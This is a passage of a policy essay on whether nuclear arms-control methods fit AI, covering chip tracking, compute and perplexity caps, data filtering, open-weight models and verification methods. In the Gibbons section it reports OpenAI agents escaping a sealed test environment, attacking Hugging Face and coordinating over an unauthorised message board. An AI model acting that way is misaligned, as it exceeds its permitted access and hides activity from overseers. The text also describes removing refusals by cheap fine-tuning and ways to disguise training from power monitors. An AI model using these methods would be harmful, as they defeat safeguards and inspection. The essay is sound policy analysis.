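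Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear rules as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. The closest AI equivalent is the advanced chip, and they think control over it is incomplete and temporary. Smugglers have moved Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have strong reasons to develop their own, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware. Models slightly behind the frontier may also be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, in which case controlling the frontier would not prevent much. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen bodies that already regulate particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

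### Chips as the scarce ingredient

The facts about chips are less discouraging than this suggests. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees with Belfield that only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

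Peter Barnett of MIRI agrees with Horowitz and Kahn that this concentration may not last. Horowitz and Kahn think a government could use a few years' lead to invest in staying ahead, whereas Barnett thinks this is the only period in which governments could still stop dangerous training. He recommends that they start tracking chips now, even if they have not decided to stop anything. Governments could, with difficulty, recover chips that had spread too widely, but Barnett thinks it almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model.

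Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an American case in which one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the MIRI draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 chips, half of Barnett's lower figure for a frontier run. Together, these chips would take about seven and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP, but little more than two days to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. A secret project limited to this many chips could therefore still complete a frontier run, though more slowly, and could easily break a low cap.

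Horowitz and Kahn's point about generality is strongest against plans to govern AI as a whole. The treaty drafts leave most AI alone and restrict the training of the most powerful models. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, but they concede that it might give its creator a lasting advantage, as the bomb did. In that case, whether a treaty could single out the few projects that lead to superintelligence would matter more than whether AI in general resembles uranium.

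Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that chips are a finite physical input, but they find nothing in AI like the line between reactor fuel and bomb material. A system that helps a chemist make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate this nuclear distinction when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France recycles plutonium from spent fuel in its power stations. Still, reactor fuel needs more work before it can explode, and inspectors may detect that work, whereas misusing a capable model may take only a different request.

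A treaty could draw its line by training compute, by what a model can do, or by the type of system.

### A line drawn by training compute

Compute is a reasonable guide to a model's ability because developers have mostly improved their models by training larger ones on more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares training compute with "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. For Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the logarithms of the two quantities lie close to a single straight line. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the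 time horizon. The data cover only two families of fairly small models, but the result supports the basic idea of capping compute.

Better training methods weaken the link between a model's training compute and its capabilities. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

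Some newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain every year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each of a series of ability levels and combines the trends into a rate of about sixtyfold. The experimental results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply a much lower rate, about 2.2-fold a year by Ho's reading.

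| Efficiency gain per year | Who uses it | What 10^24 FLOP buys after three years, in FLOP at the start | Time until 10^24 FLOP buys what 10^26 bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^27 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, upper end | 1.3 × 10^29 | 14 months |
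| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 2.2 × 10^29 | 13 to 14 months |

Ho's best guess implies that a regulator would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within three years to keep it equally effective. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone own without monitoring could perform 10^21 FLOP in under 18 hours. If the cap had to fall only threefold a year, it would reach about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years, which would take the same chips nearly four weeks.

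There is good reason to doubt the figures. Ho notes that such estimates rely on a few models, that outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train them, and that some trend lines yield absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year. A tenfold gain each year would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gap.

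A cap might also slow efficiency gains, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By extrapolation, the switch to transformers and one later change in how developers balance model size against data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, developers who could no longer use more compute would lose a large part of each year's gain, and the cap would stay effective longer than the table suggests.

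That is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates their results to 10^23. Improvements in data may not depend on scale in the same way. Ho observes that models became more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect exists but guesses that it is small by the measures AI companies use for their own progress.

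AI may be speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the testing organisation METR investigated Anthropic and found abilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This brings closer the situation Scher and colleagues warned of, in which governments would have to control how people use models as well.

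Distillation weakens a cap differently. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, and so benefits from compute already spent on the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. If that ratio held for modern models, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could reproduce most of what a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model can do, though one small language model from 2019 is weak evidence for the ratio. A freeze that keeps existing large models in use would still let developers distil them. A distilled model rarely does much better than its teacher, so distillation would mainly help laggards catch up and do little to push the frontier forward. It is a bigger problem for agreements like O'Keefe's, whose main penalty is to cut a country off from chips and models.

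A cap on training compute also misses the compute used to run a model. Since 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and usually do better when they work longer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. It also reports that reasoning was as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Barnett answers that running a model enough to be dangerous might also require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. This holds for heavy use, but less so as each answer takes less compute.

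### A line drawn by measured capability

A regulator could instead measure the model rather than the inputs. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A lower score means better prediction. Under this proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

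OpenAI tested 13 of its models on code from its own codebase and published the logarithm of each model's perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent on geometric average, and a model at 0.8 gives it about 45 per cent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.1 below the best model's score would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old pace, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

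Developers track this score throughout training, so a company could stop a run before it crossed the limit, which a test of a finished model does not allow. Scher and colleagues' objection that a test may come too late therefore applies less to such a limit. The limit is also harder to erode than a compute cap, because an algorithm that saves FLOP does not change how well a model with a given score predicts.

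Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies use different data and test texts, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it leaves out gains from reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date.

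Perplexity does not capture reasoning, which is a serious omission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later training and reasoning, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful alongside other measures and wants every frontier company to publish its scores.

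The nuclear comparison is weakest on how well a measured number predicts capability. Physicists could calculate what uranium enriched to 90 per cent can do before anyone had built a bomb. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which AI abilities would appear at which score. Direct tests of ability are not much more reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's own evaluations that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

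Even a perfect measure of general ability would not separate good uses from bad ones. Skills in mathematics and cybersecurity both emerged while OpenAI's score was falling from about 0.99 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS, so a limit on the score restricts useful and harmful skills alike. A reply to Miotti in Persuasion makes the same objection to a ban on superintelligence, since an AI that could design deadly viruses might also design a vaccine against all of them. This is a good reason to count the lost vaccine as a drawback of a ban, but it does not show that the vaccine would arrive before the virus, and it does not address an AI that nobody can control.

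### Taking the dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, but the harmful knowledge stays in the model. Anyone who can train the model further can remove the refusals. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to do this. The attack worked on an open-weight model and on a closed one, through OpenAI's service for customising models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough.

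Several recent experiments tried to produce models that never had dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of suspect terms to flag documents that might bear on biological weapons, then a classifier to decide which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute. The models had little knowledge of the subject and did as well as unfiltered ones on everything else tested. The filtering also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few dozen steps.

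Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had a more modest result the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their best filter cut a model's above-chance score on questions about weapons of mass destruction by a third, with no significant loss elsewhere. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping the rest of biology. They removed single tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models were as weak in medicine as unfiltered ones trained with about 7,000 times less compute. The filter worked better as the models grew, which is a hopeful sign for frontier models, though the models they tested were much smaller.

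Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, and so far the removal has mostly been shallow. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid the effects of the best available unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead steered knowledge of one subject into a separate set of parameters during training, then deleted those parameters. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring that knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

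*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a more robust method. An unlearned model behaves as if it were ignorant, but the knowledge stays in its parameters. A new model trained only on its outputs learns the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. The paper's version of this method distils the unlearned model into a partly scrambled copy of itself. The result was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, so durable removal is possible, but it took 60 to 80 per cent as much compute as retraining.

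These results are better than critics of the nuclear analogy usually acknowledge. When knowledge is contained in a recognisable body of text, a developer can now build a model without it, and an amateur who downloads the model would struggle to restore it. A state laboratory would have less difficulty because it has more data, more compute and its own experts. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request or through a search tool. The denatured fuel of 1946 had a similar weakness, since someone with the right equipment could make it dangerous.

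The larger limitation is that much of the danger comes from general abilities, which filtering by subject can't remove. The ability to break into computers grows out of ordinary programming skill, and no filter can remove one and keep the other. Loss of control would come from planning, persistence and research skill, which people also want in a useful assistant. Filtering could therefore make AI below a compute or capability threshold safer, mostly by reducing the risk from biological and chemical weapons, but it does little about the danger from superintelligence itself.

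### Narrow tools and general agents

A treaty could also allow specialised systems freely and restrict general ones. Much depends on how many of AI's benefits come from each.

In biology and medicine, narrow systems have a strong record. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Epoch AI estimates that training its second version took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, too little for the MIRI draft to require a report. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used a specialised program to screen for breast cancer found 29 per cent more cancers than those working without it, with 44 per cent less reading of scans. Neither system can write an essay, hold a conversation or plan an escape.

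Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using large language models, which are general-purpose, almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. They use the language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. These figures show how widely biologists use the tools but give little indication of how much each contributes. A predicted protein structure may matter more to a paper than help with its prose, but a biologist who could have only one of the two tools might find the choice hard.

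In mathematics, the advantage has shifted further toward general models. In 2024, DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold, working in ordinary language, and general models have since moved on to open research problems. A rule that permitted only narrow mathematical tools would now give up a lot of AI's value to mathematics. The MIRI draft would keep the general models that exist when it takes effect, so the loss would be whatever later models might have proved.

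Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA from the Arc Institute in California, learned from genomes across all forms of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) recovered some of the missing ability with these viruses by training the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Training compute also doesn't reliably distinguish narrow systems from general ones. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly over the MIRI cap, so a successor would need an exemption.

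Restricting general AI while allowing narrow AI is therefore a poor way to prevent misuse but a better way to prevent loss of control. A protein model might help someone make a pathogen, but it will not pursue a goal of its own. If superintelligence is the main worry, an agreement that allows AlphaFold and restricts large general agents targets roughly the right systems, though it gives up a growing share of AI's benefits. Officials would still find some products hard to classify. For example, a hospital assistant that reads records, talks to patients and books appointments is likely to be a general model, even if it is labeled as medical.

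### Copying and open-weight models

Limits that separate useful AI from dangerous AI work best before a developer finishes training. A frontier model may need tens of thousands of chips to train, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Nuclear weapons are harder to copy because each new bomb needs its own fissile material. Barnett concludes that an agreement has to prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling every machine that could run one would be far harder.

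Open-weight models limit how long companies can keep dangerous abilities behind safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The estimates probably differ because Raschka used general benchmark scores. On either estimate, an ability that a company releases behind safeguards in January may be available without those safeguards, in a model anyone can download, before the autumn.

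Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Filtering would not have helped much, because programmers use the same skill to check whether a patch works.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns against answering this with a ban on open-weight models. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so downloading one is their main way to get AI without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes expects a ban to push users towards smuggled chips, unregulated services and models from elsewhere, where nobody could supervise them. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. It comes largely from chip smuggling and from employees who use forbidden chatbots, since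 nobody has yet tried a wide ban on open-weight models. The argument that a ban would be unfair is harder to dismiss, because countries without their own data centres would lose the most from it and have had the least to do with the race.

Commercial incentives also work against tight control of AI. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, contrasts the handling of AI with what the Pentagon calls "surety", the practices that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear states guard their warheads with soldiers and locks, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely and quickly as possible. Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some of their makers say, they need the same surety as warheads, and doubts that anyone could provide it. As an example, Gibbons cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents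 escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

Gibbons's contrast applies fully only to developers that publish their parameters. A company that sells access over the internet still holds the model, guards the parameters because they are valuable, and can cut off a customer. Companies have also delayed releases or limited them to trusted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But while a government loses no income by keeping its warheads locked up, a company that holds back its best model loses sales every month, and competitors may soon offer something similar.

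## Whether limits on AI could be checked

A government that stopped training frontier models would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. Nuclear inspectors have spent decades providing this kind of proof. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares how agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet missile limits, and test bans were verified. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker versions did fail. Ordinary IAEA safeguards did not reveal secret nuclear sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

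Few states have tested the strongest verification systems, though. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build a secret fuel plant while the Additional Protocol applied to it. The IAEA also works with a lot of uncertainty. For 2021, it had not finished assessing whether 60 of the 132 states under the protocol had undeclared nuclear material.

Baker concluded that checking large-scale AI training could become about as hard as the nuclear checks that states have managed, if governments prepared for it. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable price. They would also need to set up a limited checking system early and expand it when they had the political will, since each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one.

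### Chips compared with uranium and plutonium

AI chips vary in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many operations per second.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A few commercial enrichers, plus states with their own plants | TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced printing machines |
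| How much exists | More than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of separated plutonium | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 |
| How to count it | By weight, with some error | One by one, by serial number |
| Signs at a distance | Reactors give off heat; centrifuge halls show little, but leave uranium dust for inspectors to find | Large sites use a lot of power and need cooling; small ones look ordinary |
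| How long it lasts | Thousands to millions of years | Several years |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it |

Limits on chips would be easier to check than limits on uranium because of how chips are made, how they can be counted, and how long they last. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make all the key processors, so inspectors could track every chip that leaves them. A hidden stock of chips also becomes less useful with age, but this helps only if the compute needed for a dangerous model does not fall faster than the chips wear out.

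The stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if chips never wore out, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Older chips will soon be a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could not ignore them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share.

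China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 is about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72 per cent for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Inspections would therefore take place mostly in American data centres, and China would have the most to check. American officials would worry more about undeclared chips in China.

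### Counting chips, and the ones that got away

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: getting every new chip into a monitored site, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that monitored sites obey the rules. They think the search for undeclared chips would fail first.

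New chips are the easiest to control. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Belfield would start with a unique number for each chip and an international registry, then add a record of each chip's owners and random audits. Frontier chip factories are so large and complex that a country could not easily build one in secret. If a factory refused to let inspectors track its output, members could halt production there.

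The existing stock of AI chips is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The total is also uncertain because Epoch AI relies on earnings reports, press coverage and analysts' estimates. The likely range for most of its figures spans a factor of about two. Chip makers' sales records would narrow that range.

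Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips escape a weaker system. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and would fill 66 data centres of 10,000 chips each. One table of the cases that Epoch AI collected adds up to about 157,000 chips. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. IAEA inspectors use a similar method to detect missing plutonium, looking for gaps between two sets of records.

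These figures show how easily chips get past export controls, but a treaty would probably work better. Nobody tracked the chips after their first sale, and Beijing had no duty to stop the trade. Under a treaty, China would have made a commitment of its own. The chips already in China would still be a problem, because Chinese officials may not know where they all are, and American officials would not know whether to believe any list China gave them.

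### Finding sites that nobody declared

Owners would register most large clusters themselves. Scher expects most companies to obey a law requiring this and hopes employees would report companies that don't. Other governments would still want to check, starting with electricity use and heat. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so 10,000 of them, with cooling, need about 10 megawatts.

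Four treaty plans set very different size limits. Besides the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's proposal and a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, which both set limits in operations per second. At about 10^15 operations per second for each H100, those limits convert to the following numbers of chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What someone outside would see | Limit at about this size |
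|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing unusual | Scher and colleagues: monitoring |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Miotti: licence |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Rooftop chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Aguirre: licence |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Miotti: ban |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A large industrial site with its own heavy power supply | Aguirre: ban, as in Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, who cite this speed as an example |

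Satellites work well only for the larger sites, near the bottom of the table. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four below that size. Large sites stand out because of their cooling. In the United States, 43 per cent of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night, and a 0.1-megawatt cluster is hard to pick out from millions of ordinary businesses.

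Those results assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They caution that the 10-megawatt line rests on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may see more. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean.

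A low cap is safer in principle but much easier to break in secret than a high one. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 28 hours. It would need about four months for 10^26 FLOP and more than three years for 10^27, the limit in Aguirre's and Miotti's plans. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high cap with the tools they have, but it would allow more capable models as training methods improve.

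### Confirming something the inspector must not see

A registered data centre raises the opposite problem. Inspectors know where it is, but the owner does not want them to see the models, the customers' data or any military work inside. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a version of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American inspectors under the INF Treaty told the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking but permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Neither these inspectors nor the X-ray team at Votkinsk had to open anything.

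Physicists have designed stricter checks for the warheads themselves, but no arms treaty has used them. An attribute check tests whether an object has a certain property, such as containing more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation with that of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. In both, a device called an information barrier takes the reading and shows the inspector only a green or a red light.

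It is still unclear who should build the barrier. If the host builds it, it might pass an empty box, and if the inspectors build it, it might record the warhead's design. Physicists at Princeton have proposed a method that avoids electronics. The host loads a set of detectors in advance with the complement of the expected reading, so that a genuine warhead produces a flat result that reveals nothing about its design. The inspectors then choose at random which detectors to use on each object, so the host risks being caught if it cheats.

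The designers of AI inspections face the same dispute over whose device to trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three main kinds of technical check that researchers have proposed, which it calls layers. One uses features inside the chips, another intercepts the data passing between chips, and a third measures things like power use. The paper adds whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each layer, fully built, could catch violations on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

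### Watching the power supply

During training, a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. Power use is much less regular when the chips are answering users' questions.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations with a meter that takes two readings a second, it caught at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators claimed to be serving users, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight ways of hiding they tried, only widely varying the amount of work in each step was effective. At its best, this hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false alarm on one honest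 run in a thousand. In small-scale training, hiding this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

The best evidence from real hardware comes from a single chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 five-second recordings of the current into an Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Software told training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. When the researchers disguised training in four ways, their detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time without having seen them in advance, but did worse on the fourth. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) extends this to a harder case, in which bursts of training are hidden among the answers the chip is declared to be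 producing.

A power meter reveals what kind of work is going on, but not the content of a model or a customer's question, which makes it a rough counterpart to the neutron detector. Spies can sometimes work out a secret key from fine variations in a chip's power use, so a slow meter on the whole building protects secrets better than a fast probe on one chip. A meter can show that training is happening, which is enough to verify a ban on all training, but it cannot show whether a permitted run has stayed within its rules.

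### Re-running the work

A second approach checks the calculations themselves. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, proposes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains a version of the scheme, which it calls the Glass Perimeter:

1. Data enters and leaves the building by optical fibre. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, gives the rival state's computer a copy of everything that leaves.
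2. That computer turns each output into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit changes and reveals nothing about the contents. It may send out only the fingerprint, a counter and a signature, and the owner checks this message first.
3. The rival picks outputs at random. The owner takes the original question and the model to a sealed room in the data centre, where each side's computer repeats the calculation.
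4. Only a verdict leaves the room.

No one has found a way to prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have planted such functions by changing a chip's chemistry without visibly changing its layout. Each side avoids this problem by relying on chips it chose itself.

The random checks work like a quality inspection. If a share f of the work breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − f)^n, or roughly e^(−fn). This falls to 5 per cent when fn is about 3. So after 300 clean checks an inspector can be 95 per cent sure that less than 1 per cent of the work was forbidden, and after 10,000 clean checks, equally sure that less than 0.03 per cent was.

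Larger data centres need more checks to enforce a compute cap, because the cap is an absolute amount. The explanation's claim that the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre is true for a run that uses a fixed share of the site's compute. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up 12 per cent of one day's work, or 1 per cent of twelve days' work. At 300 checks a day, about 35 would land on the run either way, so running it slowly wouldn't help the cheat avoid detection. At a site with a million H100s, the same rate of checking would land only three or four checks on the run, and the chance of missing it altogether would be about 3 per cent.

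The scheme has two gaps. It was meant for models that answer questions, and training is harder to repeat because the whole data centre works on one calculation for weeks. Newer methods that let separate groups of chips train for a while before they exchange results might allow an inspector to repeat one group's share. The scheme also misses work that sends nothing out, so an owner could answer every query honestly and train a secret model on chips it had declared idle. Baker and colleagues would close this second gap by using power meters to estimate the total computing done and re-running to confirm the declared part. If the two didn't match, some computing had not been declared.

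*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the fingerprinting step. It states that it does not address undeclared clusters or whether a truthfully declared job is allowed.

Chips could also report on themselves, which would give the most detail. Scher calls this the gold standard but notes that the state being inspected would own the chips and could tamper with them. A cruder option is to restrict the cables. Training needs fast connections between large numbers of chips, and serving users mostly does not, so slow links between small groups of chips would hamper training while still allowing the chips to serve users, without anyone reading any data. Better methods of training across scattered chips would weaken this check. If none of these checks satisfies both sides, inspectors could switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap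 and Barten count on this as the last resort, but it gives up the civilian benefits that limits modeled on nuclear arms control are supposed to protect.

### What exists in December 2026

| Check | What leaves the site | Furthest it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and cameras at the gates | A count of chips moving in and out | Established practice at other sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Governments could start now; how well it would work is unclear |
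| Power meters | The pattern of electricity use | Measurements on one chip; simulations of a data centre |
| Splitters and re-running | Fingerprints and verdicts | A pilot in progress on one rack of H200s |
| Checks built into chips | Signed reports from the chip | Some security features in use; none safe against a state that owns the chips |
| Slow links between chips | Nothing | A proposal |

The pilot belongs to Amodo, a British-based hardware firm that also supplied equipment for some of the power measurements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well. The field most needs this kind of evidence, because a method that withstands its own designers' attempts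 to defeat it may not withstand a state's.

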